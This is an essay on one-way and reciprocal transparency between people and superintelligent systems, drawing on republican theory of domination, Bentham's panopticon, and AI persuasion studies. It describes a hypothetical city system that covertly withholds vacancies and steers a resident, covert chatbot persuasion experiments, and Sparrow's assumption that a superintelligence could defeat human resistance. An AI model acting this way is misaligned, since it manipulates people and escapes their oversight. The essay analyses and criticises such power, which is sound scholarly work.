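# One-way and reciprocal transparency between humans and superintelligent systems

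## What one-way and reciprocal transparency mean

Transparency between two parties describes how much each can find out about the other. It is one-way when A can read B but B cannot read A, and reciprocal when each can read the other to a comparable degree and for comparable purposes. Philosophers and reformers have argued about the difference for more than two centuries, mostly in discussing prisons, masters and governments. The difference also matters for superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, because such a system might read people closely while people could understand little about it.

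Suppose a city runs its job exchange, clinics and evening courses through a benevolent superintelligent system. The system can predict from years of messages, purchases and journeys that one resident will accept the first job offered after a rejection, and will drop a course if the bill comes before the first lesson. So it holds back a poor vacancy until a better one opens, sends the bill a month late, and puts a particular doctor at the top of her list. The resident benefits, but she does not know which vacancies the system held back. When she asks why it acted as it did, it either refuses to answer or gives an explanation she cannot follow.

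She has not been harmed, and she might well approve if she knew. The remaining questions are whether her position is still objectionable, and whether it would be less so if she could read the system as well as it reads her.

### Withheld and not understood

A person or system is legible, or readable, to an observer who can find out its traits, reasons and likely actions, and opaque to one who cannot. It may be opaque because someone withholds the information or because the observer cannot understand it. The resident faces both problems, since she is refused some information and cannot understand the explanation she is given.

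Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, likewise treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and grades it by who does not know how the system reached its output. Under "shallow" opacity, only the people affected by the output do not know. For example, a bank tells an applicant that the system has declined the application but gives no reasons, although it could find them out. Under "standard" or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either. A neural network learns patterns from data, and the programmers who trained it cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. Under "deep" opacity, the experts could not possibly know, however carefully the system was built.

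A court can end shallow opacity by ordering the bank to disclose what it knows. The same order achieves little when the system is a black box, because the bank has no useful explanation to disclose. Someone has to do the research first, and it may fail. In practice, a decision will often involve both kinds of opacity, and an operator who could explain part of it has a motive to claim that no one can explain any of it.

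Müller's argument for deep opacity is that nobody can say everything a dataset might reveal, because nobody knows what future methods will extract from it or what other data someone will combine with it. This does not establish that humans could never understand a superintelligence's reasons. But if nobody can tell what the resident's records will reveal, then besides not understanding the system, she cannot tell how much it can know about her. Müller concludes that people in that position cannot give informed consent to the use of their data.

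A person who asks "why?" about a decision usually wants a justification in terms of reasons, as Müller points out, and a causal account may not supply one. For example, the resident could read a complete log of the computation that moved the doctor to the top of the list and still not know whether the reason was her health or the clinic's budget. People don't expect total transparency from one another either. They expect some justification, and more of it when the stakes are high.

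### The four arrangements

Each party either can or cannot read the other, which gives four possible arrangements.

| | People can read the system | People cannot read the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system can read people** | Both readable: the resident can find out what the system predicts about her, what it did with the prediction and why | Only people readable: the city as described |
| **The system cannot read people** | Only the system readable: a published formula that works out a benefit from two or three figures | Neither readable: a system that designs proteins by methods nobody can follow and holds no data about anyone |

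Most tools that people have lived with are like the published formula. Anyone with patience can work out what they do, and they hold no information about their users. Readers used to such tools may find the city's arrangement strange. It would have been more familiar to a servant in a great house, whose employers knew a good deal about the servants and explained little to them.

Real cases will fall between the cells, and the definition of reciprocal transparency has two conditions that are easy to fail. The first, comparable degree, rules out a trade in which the system holds a lifetime of someone's records and publishes a two-page statement of principles in return. It also rules out full disclosure in a form that no human can use, since an observer who cannot understand the disclosure cannot read the system. The second condition, comparable purposes, is less obvious. The city's system reads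 the resident to predict what she will do and to act on the prediction. If she may inspect its energy use and past error rates, but nothing that would help her anticipate or respond to what it does to her, the purposes are not comparable.

"People" is also imprecise here, because the engineers who maintain the system may understand a fair amount of it while the resident understands none. Whether their understanding can substitute for hers is one of the harder questions about reciprocity.

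### Domination and the kind master

The word "domination" comes from the republican theory of freedom, developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit and others, which holds that to be free is not to be dominated. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes as seminal the three-part definition from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. Someone has dominating power over another to the extent that they have "the capacity to interfere", "on an arbitrary basis", "in certain choices that the other is in a position to make". Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that "arbitrary" is descriptive and means something like "unchecked", so calling a power arbitrary does not imply that anyone has used it badly. A person is therefore dominated when they are subject to another's power to interfere in their choices and do not control that power, whether or not it is used.

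The standard illustration is a slave whose master is too kind or too lazy to interfere. The slave may do as he likes for years, but he is still unfree because he can do so only as long as the master is willing. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century theorist of liberty, considered a choice free when every option is an open door. Pettit adds, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, that there must also be no doorkeeper who could close one.

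Interference, in this theory, includes not only force but also removing an option, replacing it with a worse version, and misrepresenting it. The city's system removes an option when it holds back a vacancy, and it could do the other two at any time. On Pettit's account, the resident can be dominated without knowing it and may learn of it only afterwards, though the dominating party must know that it has the power. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, adds a condition of dependency, which holds when leaving the relationship would impose unreasonable hardship on the weaker party. A resident who could easily find work and a doctor elsewhere would be in a better position than one who could not.

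One dispute about the concept that matters for machines is whether the mere capacity to interfere with someone is enough for domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* reports the complaint that a naturally persuasive person has the capacity to talk gullible people out of their savings, yet it seems odd to say he dominates them while he minds his own business. Gädeke answers that a capacity to interfere amounts to domination only when norms and institutions sustain it. The law backs a slaveholder, whereas a mugger in a park may have only a gun and an opportunity. By that test, the city's system looks more like the slaveholder, since the city has made it the way to get access to jobs and clinics.

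The other dispute is whether something that is not an agent can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Blunt's thought experiment in which a legislator programs automatons to enforce his will against a subordinate group and then dies. Nobody can reprogram the automatons, and they are too simple to count as agents. If this is domination, the dominating party can only be the system of automatons itself. Republicans mostly prefer to look for an agent. A superintelligence that models people well enough to steer them seems more likely than the automatons to count as an agent, but someone who doubts that it is one can ask the same questions about the people who run it.

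### From the inspector's lodge to Feinberg's seminar

People worried about unseen watchers long before computers existed. In 1787 the English reformer Jeremy Bentham wrote a series of letters from Russia about a circular building that his brother had devised. In *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, Bentham places the cells around the circumference and the inspector's lodge at the centre. Large outer windows light the cells. The lodge's windows have blinds, and partitions inside it block any light that might show the prisoners whether somebody is there. Bentham describes the essence of the plan as the inspector's central position combined with devices for "seeing without being seen". Ideally, he writes, an inspector would watch each prisoner at every instant. Because that is impossible, the next best thing is for each prisoner always to have reason to believe he is being watched and never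 to be able to satisfy himself that he is not.

Bentham also asked who would watch the inspectors, and thought the building's design solved the problem. The head keeper could see the under-keepers as easily as they saw the prisoners, which would protect prisoners from neglect and abuse. The prison would also be open to the public, "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". Curious visitors would serve as the superintendent's deputies while he did his duty, and as witnesses and judges if he did not.

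This is an early proposal for making the watcher visible, but it lets the public observe the inspector without letting the prisoners see any more than before. In a footnote, Bentham even allows that a rail might keep visitors back from the cells and that the prison might, in some cases, forbid all conversation between visitors and prisoners. Each visitor who comes to check on the inspector also becomes another person watching the prisoners.

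The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the building famous again. *Discipline & Punish* (Foucault, 1995), first published in 1975, describes it as a machine for separating seeing from being seen. Foucault writes of the inmate: "He is seen, but he does not see". The inmate always has the tower in view but can never tell whether anyone is in it, so he begins to police himself. Foucault concludes that the watcher's identity and motive do not matter, because idle curiosity, malice and a philosopher's thirst for knowledge would all produce the same effect. If he is right, the benevolence of the city's system makes no difference to this effect, at least for residents who know that it is watching.

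Foucault somewhat overstates how little real watching the scheme required. Bentham wanted each prisoner under actual inspection as much of the time as possible, because he expected prisoners to try small offences and soon learn whether the inspection was loose or strict. Foucault does account for the open doors. *Discipline & Punish* grants that they turn the prison into a "transparent building", in which society as a whole can supervise the exercise of power, and then argues that the panoptic scheme was bound to spread through society without losing any of its properties. On this reading, public oversight might keep the director honest without weakening discipline.

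Neither writer asks what would change if the inmates could also watch their observers. The philosopher Judith Andre came close to asking this in *Privacy as a value and as a right* (1986). She denies that there is any right to privacy as such, because one person's interest in not being known does not clearly outweigh another's interest in knowing, and a society without mutual knowledge would be impossible. But she considers privacy and control over it to be goods that a society should, other things being equal, make equally available to everyone. Andre uses this to explain why prisons and some mental institutions dehumanise the people in them. In her view, the trouble is mainly that the inmates know the staff far less well than the staff know them, rather than that the staff know them completely. The staff also have a great deal of control over what they disclose about themselves, while the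 inmates have very little.

The passage is weak evidence because it is an explanation within a philosophical argument, with no testimony from inmates or comparison between institutions. It also doesn't establish whether the asymmetry of knowledge is a source of the staff's power or a by-product of it. Andre calls it "one aspect of the asymmetry of power", which fits either reading. Guards who kept no secrets would still have the keys, so secrecy is not their only source of power.

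### The thesis and its rivals

The thesis to be tested is that being legible to a system subjects a person to domination mainly when the system isn't legible to her. On this view, the resident's trouble comes mainly from the system knowing more about her than she knows about it, and making the system legible to her would remove most of that trouble. David Brin's 1998 book *The Transparent Society* is a well-known argument for this kind of remedy.

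One rival view is that the basic problem is uncontrolled power, and that knowledge matters only as far as it adds to that power or helps to check it. The example of the kind master already suggests this, and Pettit describes a stronger version in a conversation with the magazine Persuasion. In this Roman image, the master is gullible as well as gentle, so the slave can easily outwit him. The slave understands the master better than the master understands him, but the Romans still considered him a slave.

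The other rival view is that being read is wrong in itself. Some philosophers hold that respect for persons includes choosing not to look too far inside them, an attitude known as opacity respect. On this view, reading the other party in return is a second intrusion and does not make up for the first.

These views have different implications for particular arrangements. If the system and the resident can read each other fully but she still cannot stop it or change what it does, the thesis implies that most of the domination has gone. The power view implies that all of it remains, and the last view implies that she has been wronged whether or not anyone dominates her. If neither can read the other and the system controls the city's food supply, the thesis gives little reason to object, at least on grounds of legibility, while the power view implies that the residents are as dominated as people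 can be.

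## How knowledge of a person becomes power over that person

Learning about a person can add to one's power over her, and the legal scholar Andrew Roberts gives an account of how in *Privacy in the Republic* (2019). He takes privacy to be the condition in which other people have neither physical access to someone nor information about her, and argues that republicans should value it because it keeps others from acquiring dominating power. His account follows Pettit's three kinds of interference: removal, replacement and misrepresentation.

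### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting options

Roberts's example of removal is a secret database that a group of large British construction companies kept on 3,200 workers they saw as troublemakers. The police reportedly supplied some of the information, and one worker's file ran to 36 pages. Roberts infers that anyone on the list would have lost all prospect of a job in the industry. Workers who did not know about the database also had no say in whether it should exist or on what terms.

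The companies could refuse to hire people long before they had a list. But they needed builders, so they could hardly refuse everybody, and without information they could not tell which applicants they would object to. The database made their power to reject applicants much easier to use, because they could turn away a few thousand people and carry on as usual with the rest.

An observer who cannot remove an option may still be able to penalize it. Singapore could not stop men from meeting, but Roberts cites a provision then in its penal code that punished "gross indecency" between men, in public or in private, with up to two years in prison. Roberts considers the penalty itself the interference, and the observer's knowledge affects the chance of discovery. If the penalty is L and the chance of discovery is p, the expected penalty is p × L. With a two-year sentence and a one in a hundred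 chance of discovery, the expected time in prison is about a week. If discovery is certain, it is the full two years under the same law.

Misrepresentation depends most directly on knowing the individual. Suppose someone forwards me an email in which you admit to being afraid of Smith. If I want you to stay away from a party, I need only mention that Smith may be there. Roberts argues that a person who knows your fears and wishes can emphasize whichever consequences will lead you to do what they want.

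He also discusses the American retailer Target, which inferred from purchases such as unscented lotion and magnesium supplements that a customer was probably pregnant, and then flooded her with advertisements. This is a less convincing case of misrepresentation, because an accurate advertisement for a cot does not mislead an expectant mother. Roberts grants that some customers might welcome it. The case is still a good example of reading, because the customer had not told the shop anything.

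### The observer who never acts

An observer can also control someone without interfering. In what Pettit calls invigilation, the watcher lets a person choose as she likes but stands ready to step in if the watcher dislikes her choice. Once she notices, she has a reason to be cautious and deferential, and the watcher may never need to intervene. Roberts adds that watching her remotely may secure compliance better than standing over her, since she can never be sure that she isn't being watched.

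Roberts imagines that someone reads his internet browsing history, finds something shameful in it and tells a second person, while a third overhears. One of them says they can't promise to keep it quiet. He might ask what he could do to keep them quiet, try to win their favor, or avoid them. He can still do everything he could do before, but he now has to plan around other people's moods, and that takes effort he could have spent on whatever else he wanted to do.

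*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes a milder case. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window, because otherwise advertisements for rings would appear on other devices and might give him away. The advertiser has not threatened him and presumably has no interest in spoiling his proposal, but he still has to work around what it might do.

The hardest case is the one in which the observer never acts and the person never finds out. Roberts had already described it in *A republican account of the value of privacy* (2015) as a case that liberal theories of privacy struggle to explain. Those theories can explain the harm when an observer interferes, or when a person merely knows that someone has observed her. The philosopher Beate Roessler, for example, argues that people need control over how they present themselves, and that someone who knows her secret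 is out starts to see herself through other people's eyes and to act less as she would have chosen. But if a person never learns that she was observed, her behaviour and self-image stay the same, so a change in either cannot explain the harm.

Suppose a manager secretly learns something that would let him dismiss an employee, and keeps it to himself because he likes her. She still has her job, but it now depends on his continuing to like her. Roberts thinks the employee has lost freedom, for the same reason that the slave of a kind master is unfree. Her ignorance might make her position worse in one respect, since she doesn't know she has reason to flatter him, look for other work or challenge what he has on file.

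David Archard, another philosopher, doubts that knowledge alone has this effect. He argues that a person who hesitates because others know something about her must fear how they might use it, and that anyone deterred by their knowledge alone has a weak personality. Roberts replies with evidence that people do mind others knowing about them. In a survey for a British government committee that reported in 1972, respondents ranked privacy the most important of seven social or civil rights issues. Participants in a study by Christena Nippert-Eng thought the threat to their sense of self was far more serious than the practical damage.

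This reply helps only with people who know they have lost privacy, so the argument about dependence has to cover those who never find out. Archard's remark about uses is also more damaging than the one about weak personalities, because it raises the question of what a particular observer could do with the information.

### Information and the means to act on it

Roberts writes that covert watching is harmful "to the extent that" the watcher acquires power to interfere, which does not imply that the watcher always does. A tourist who found the construction blacklist on a train could have read about all 3,200 workers but could not have kept any of them from working unless he passed it on, while a site manager with the same file could have turned them away that morning. So information gives power only to someone who also has, or can get, a way to act on it. The means needed vary with the kind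 of interference.

| What the observer does | What the observer must know | What else the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an option | Whom to refuse | Control over a job, loan or service |
| Attaches a penalty | Who has done the forbidden thing | The ability to punish |
| Misrepresents an option | What the person fears or wants | A way to reach her, and some credibility |
| Invigilates | What the person is choosing | Readiness to do one of these things |

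Shameful secrets are unusual because almost anyone who learns one can harm the person it concerns by repeating it. This makes Roberts's example of the browsing history persuasive, but the example is a poor guide to personal data in general, since a stranger who learns someone's shoe size gains no power over her.

Schneier on Security's *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* reports a lecture in which Nissenbaum, a professor at New York University, rejected the view that the law should regulate only the use of data and not its collection. She argued that the problem is one of domination in Pettit's sense. A good reason to agree is that records outlast the circumstances in which they were gathered. A company that can do nothing with its files today may later sell them to an employer or an insurer, and by then it will be too late to object to the collection.

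*How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) goes further and argues that a state can dominate its citizens through its capacity for mass surveillance, even if it never carries any out. This is plausible for a state, which already has police, courts and tax offices and lacks only the information, but much less plausible for a hobbyist with a good camera. The city's system is like the state in this respect because it controls the vacancies, the bills and the order of the doctors on the list, so it can immediately act on anything new it learns about the resident.

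Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion and are free of human moods and pride. If so, an algorithm's power isn't arbitrary in the way a person's is. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the institution using the algorithm, or the algorithm may simply transmit its creators' will. The argument works fairly well for a published benefit formula, but badly for a system that decides case by case, from its own predictions, which vacancy to hold back from whom, because such a system has about as much discretion as any official.

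### How much knowing someone helps in persuading her

Researchers have tested one part of this chain at scale by measuring how persuasive AI models are and whether personal information makes them more persuasive. A large increase would support the claim that knowing a person makes it easier to steer her.

The effect so far is small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the models' arguments:

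- They gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations labelled with those details and nine demographic and political facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a separate model to use all of this information in choosing the most persuasive reply.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

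Learning what persuades people in general seems to have helped more. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the model rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-source models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial ones. Telling models to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

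Later work also suggests that a model can persuade people without a profile of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the models shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

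The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human speed and length, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. Olejnik (2026) likewise argues in *Weaponising AI* that political actors can sway people by generating large amounts of plausible information, without relying on psychological profiles.

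Some evidence points the other way. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and users credited the comments with changing their views 137 times. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the personalised comments were the most persuasive. But the forum had not authorised the experiment, and the researchers abandoned it, so it deserves less weight than the much larger British experiments.

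The 0.43-point figure isn't conclusive either. A rating, a few written reasons and nine background facts reveal far less about a person than years of messages, purchases and journeys. Models that weren't given these details could also learn about the participant during the conversation, which averaged seven turns. And political opinion may be the wrong place to look for a large effect, because the arguments for a tax are much the same for everyone, while the best time to send a bill varies from person to person.

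### From the experiment to everyday life

Single conversations with a persuasive model have moved opinion in other experiments too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two surveys with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points.

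The evidence that a watcher could steer people unnoticed is much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

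Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no sign outside the studies of the persuasive power they report. The effects of a single conversation also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. However, the stealth experiment measures what happens when a subject comes up by chance, while a system that also ran someone's job exchange and clinic could choose when to raise it.

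Much of what these experiments measure is not interference in the republican sense. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. A model that changes someone's mind with accurate, relevant facts has not misrepresented their options.

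In the 2026 experiments, people could not tell when a model was misleading them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. A system that misrepresented someone's options might therefore go undetected, even if it knew nothing about her in particular.

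Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do reduces its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues, while a simple label did little. This supports the thesis on the narrow point that part of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing its purpose. Such disclosure may be harder for a superintelligence, whose reasons for an action might not fit on a card.

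The persuasion studies do not cover the other two kinds of interference. The construction companies did not need to change a worker's mind to keep him off their sites, and the city's system selects which jobs the resident sees rather than trying to persuade her to take one. If personalisation adds little to persuasion, one route from knowledge to power is weaker, but probably not the one the city's system mostly uses.

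### When reading is cheap and covers everyone

The construction blacklist depended on people willing to pass on information and keep files. This work limits how many people anyone can watch, so watchers tend to concentrate on those who already worry them. A superintelligence could learn about each additional person with almost no extra work. Instead of 3,200 files, the companies could then have one on every worker in the country, including those who had never given an employer any trouble.

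A superintelligent system could also read people continuously. Bentham's prison relied on the prisoners' belief that the inspector might be looking, but a system that watched everyone all the time would not need that belief. It would also make it almost certain that any violation of any rule would be discovered. Many rules are bearable partly because nobody enforces them fully, and a city that could detect every late payment and undeclared odd job would have far more power over its residents without passing any new laws.

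Collecting records on everyone makes it easier to infer facts about people who disclose little. Target could make its guess about a customer who had told it nothing because it had records of what other customers bought. With records of a whole population, a system could fill the gaps in one resident's file from what happened to people who resemble her. Even if she told the clinic nothing about her health, the system might infer nearly as much about her as about a neighbour who told it everything. She can't know which of her purchases or journeys make this possible, so she can't know what to withhold.

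It is uncertain how accurately a system could learn to read a person. Individuals may be harder to predict than crowds, which could partly explain why personalisation has added so little so far. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computation makes a model about 1.6 points more persuasive, but that estimate comes from models available by 2025 and is a weak basis for predictions about a superintelligence.

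But even an inaccurate reader can have power if it controls a person's options. The construction companies listed people they took to be troublemakers, and a man they were wrong about still lost the work. If the city's system wrongly predicts that the resident will drop a course, it can still give her place to someone else, and she will never get to prove it wrong by finishing.

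## Whether one-way observation is what makes power dominating

The construction companies already had power over builders, and the blacklist made that power easier to use. But power over someone is not always domination. A tax inspector can take part of a shopkeeper's income, and republicans do not object as long as the shopkeeper and her fellow citizens control what inspectors may do. So a test of the thesis about one-way reading has to separate being unable to see the powerful party from being unable to control it.

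### What counts as control

Uncontrolled powers to interfere are common, and some are trivial. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit therefore argues that someone dominates a person, and not just one of her choices, only if they have such power over her "basic liberties". These are the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house, associating with others and making contracts. A system that decides which jobs and doctors a resident hears about threatens these liberties, while one that can only reorder her music playlist does not.

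Nobody can have perfect protection against everyone else, so Pettit needs a standard for how much is enough. Under his "eyeball test", people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference, whatever they feel. A slave has good reason to fear his master even if he is brave enough to defy him, whereas a timid man may cringe before a neighbour who can do nothing to him. The protection need not always come from the law. A rich man's neighbours may be able to look him in the eye if everyone would shun him for bullying them.

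A state has to make laws, collect taxes and punish offenders, so it cannot pass the test by keeping out of people's lives. Its citizens therefore need to control it together. Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, describes control as influence that pushes the state in a direction people find acceptable. Roughly, this influence must be individualized (each person has a share in it), unconditioned (it does not depend on the state's goodwill) and efficacious (it works).

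Elections provide some of this influence, but a majority can still ignore one person. She also needs contestation, the ability to challenge particular decisions effectively in the courts, the media or the streets. Contestation can include breaking the law. Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019) that someone who publicly breaks a law and accepts the punishment opposes that law without rejecting the state's power to punish.

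A person can challenge a government decision and lose without being dominated. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near her house and rejects her objections. Pettit's "tough-luck test" is whether the system, working properly, would have put the prison there whatever the officials felt about her. If so, she has had bad luck, and she need not see the decision as the work of a hostile will.

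### A master's diary and a silent jury

Suppose a slave finds his master's diary and reads it every night. He learns that the master plans to sell him in the spring, quarrels with his own brother and is generous after a good dinner. Soon he can predict what the master will do, so he asks for favours after dinner and keeps out of the way when the brother visits. He still cannot refuse the sale, and the diary has made him better at the cautious, deferential planning that republicans regard as a sign of domination.

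The diary might give the slave some leverage if it recorded a crime, because he could threaten to expose the master unless he was treated carefully. But the threat works only if a magistrate or a rival would act on a slave's word, so the slave gains control only because someone else has power over the master. Hamilton uses Pettit's term "antipower" for what people in the slave's position lack, a power they could exercise in return. Republicans want that kind of reciprocity, and observing the master is at most a means to it.

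Being able to observe those in power without controlling them might even make things worse. Hall, in *A Republican Critique of Transparency*, argues that a regime that is open about its surveillance but gives citizens no say over the rules merely publicises its power. People become more aware of what it could do to them, so they censor themselves and flatter those in power more. This prediction about behaviour might not hold everywhere, but the slave is equally unfree before and after he finds the diary, whether or not it distresses him.

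The philosopher Niko Kolodny would describe the slave's situation differently. He objects mainly to subordination, which means being ranked as another person's inferior. As Pettit explains this view, subordination holds only between individual human beings, and only where they register the difference in power, for instance because the stronger one exercises it or the weaker one submits. Subordination is therefore a poor guide to hidden reading by machines. Domination can exist whether or not anyone has noticed the system. The system itself would not subordinate anyone in either case, although the people running it might if everybody knew about it.

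Suppose a jury convicts a man and gives no reasons. He will never know what the jurors said to one another, but he heard the evidence, his lawyer could answer it, and an appeal court can overturn the verdict. After the trial, none of the jurors has any further power over him. He seems less dominated than a defendant whose judge writes a long, clear opinion that no one can overturn.

However, the jury's silence hides only one part of an otherwise open process. The charge, the evidence and the judge's instructions are all on record, and the man's lawyer will base the appeal on them. If they were secret too, he would still have a right to appeal, but his lawyer would have nothing to argue. So people can control a decision-maker without seeing its reasoning, but probably not if everything else about the decision is also hidden.

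The example of the slave shows that domination can occur without opacity, and the example of the convicted man shows that opacity does not always lead to domination. Power is therefore dominating because of a lack of control over it, not because observation is one-way. The thesis is still partly right, because the secret trial shows that opacity can make a formal means of control useless.

### What opacity does to an appeal

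Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, explains the connection through causes. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Suppose she is turned down for a job, and better references would have improved her chances with the rest of her application unchanged. Her weak references then explain why she did not get the job, and knowing this tells her something she could change. If the system is opaque to her, then by definition she lacks this knowledge.

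Vaassen's main example is an imaginary algorithm, GOV-1, that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire. It picks better candidates than any human team or rival algorithm. Applicants can demand that someone reconsider their case without AI, the government answers for any mistakes, and people trust it. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, go on an exchange programme or stay in the student union. Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals, even when a system is reliable and fair and people can challenge its decisions.

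GOV-1 resembles the jury because applicants can challenge decisions that nobody explains. By the republican test, they have a good deal of control. The student loses the ability to plan, but people can lose that without anyone dominating them, as farmers do when they can't predict the weather.

But the student may need the same knowledge to use her right of review. To contest a decision, a person has to know that someone made it, have some ground for thinking it wrong, know what she wants changed, and find a body with the power to change it. A rejected GOV-1 applicant at least knows about the rejection, so she can ask for a second opinion even though she can't say where the first one went wrong. The resident of the city is worse off because she doesn't know that the system held back a vacancy. Even if the city gave her free lawyers and a tribunal that could reverse any decision, she would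 never file a complaint about it.

On Vaassen's account, she mainly needs to know the robust patterns that connect facts about people to what happens to them, so she could use the tribunal without understanding everything about the system. Testers can look for these patterns without examining the system's internals. They build what researchers call a "glass box" around the system and record how its outputs vary with its inputs.

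Vaassen has reservations about this method. Someone using it may mistake a correlation for a cause, and the smallest change that would alter an outcome differs from person to person. One mortgage applicant might find it easier to earn more than to move to another postcode, while her neighbour might find moving easier. The method also works better for a system that treats everyone by the same pattern than for one that tailors its treatment to each resident.

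### A friendly master

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, said in 1970 that once computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might become their pets. Some researchers hope to avoid relying on luck by building a "friendly" superintelligence that would reliably care about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if they succeeded, people would be no freer than a pet with a kind owner and the run of the house.

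Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would be like a benevolent dictator, whose power is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it. Sparrow sees some merit in an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, but insists that power must be "hostage to reason". The powerful party has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens have to be able to stop it if they are not convinced. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt.

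Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if designers instead guaranteed that the AI would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI that *could not* act against human interests would leave people free. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that it would still be a genuine agent with them. A fixed idea of what is good for people might also differ from their own.

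Under Sparrow's condition, citizens must understand a justification to accept or reject it, and they must have the strength to act on a rejection. Readability helps only with the first requirement. If the AI published every step of its reasoning in plain language, people would be in the position of the slave with the diary, and Sparrow's argument would still apply.

The argument depends on the assumption that a superintelligence could overcome human resistance. For Pettit, an agent dominates only if it already has the power to interfere, not if it merely might acquire that power. A superintelligence on an isolated computer, with no control over anyone's work or food and no way to gain it, would therefore not yet dominate anyone. The city's system already does, because the city has put it in charge of jobs and clinics.

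In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. Luck applies Sparrow's reasoning to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good being could interfere in anyone's choices, and people could neither control nor remove it. If the reasoning is sound, everyone who values freedom should hope that no such being exists. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept.

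Luck then compares two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity to develop technologies that slowly corrupt it, until people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. The attack goes ahead in the first future, where the AI is unable to act against human interests, but in the second the AI is able to and stops it. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free, which means having as much freedom as is compatible with the existence of an agent that interferes only when it is right to.

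Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some power to dominate their children in order to raise them well, because without it the children would not get adequate care and intimacy. Luck grants that adults are not children and uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

Sparrow's paper largely answers this. It allows that people might have good reason to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat. So Sparrow could agree with Luck that the exchange might be worth making, while insisting that people would give up their freedom by making it. Sparrow could also object that Luck's agent decides for itself when interference is right, and that nobody can correct it if it judges badly. Pettit similarly argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that if a state imposes an independent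 will on its citizens, neither the benefits it provides nor the expertise and virtue of its officials can justify its power.

The two futures also don't fully support Luck's argument. They show that somebody should be able to stop humanity from exterminating its neighbours, but not that whoever has this power must be beyond anyone's control. Courts and military alliances sometimes stop people from doing terrible things, and they answer to others for how they do it.

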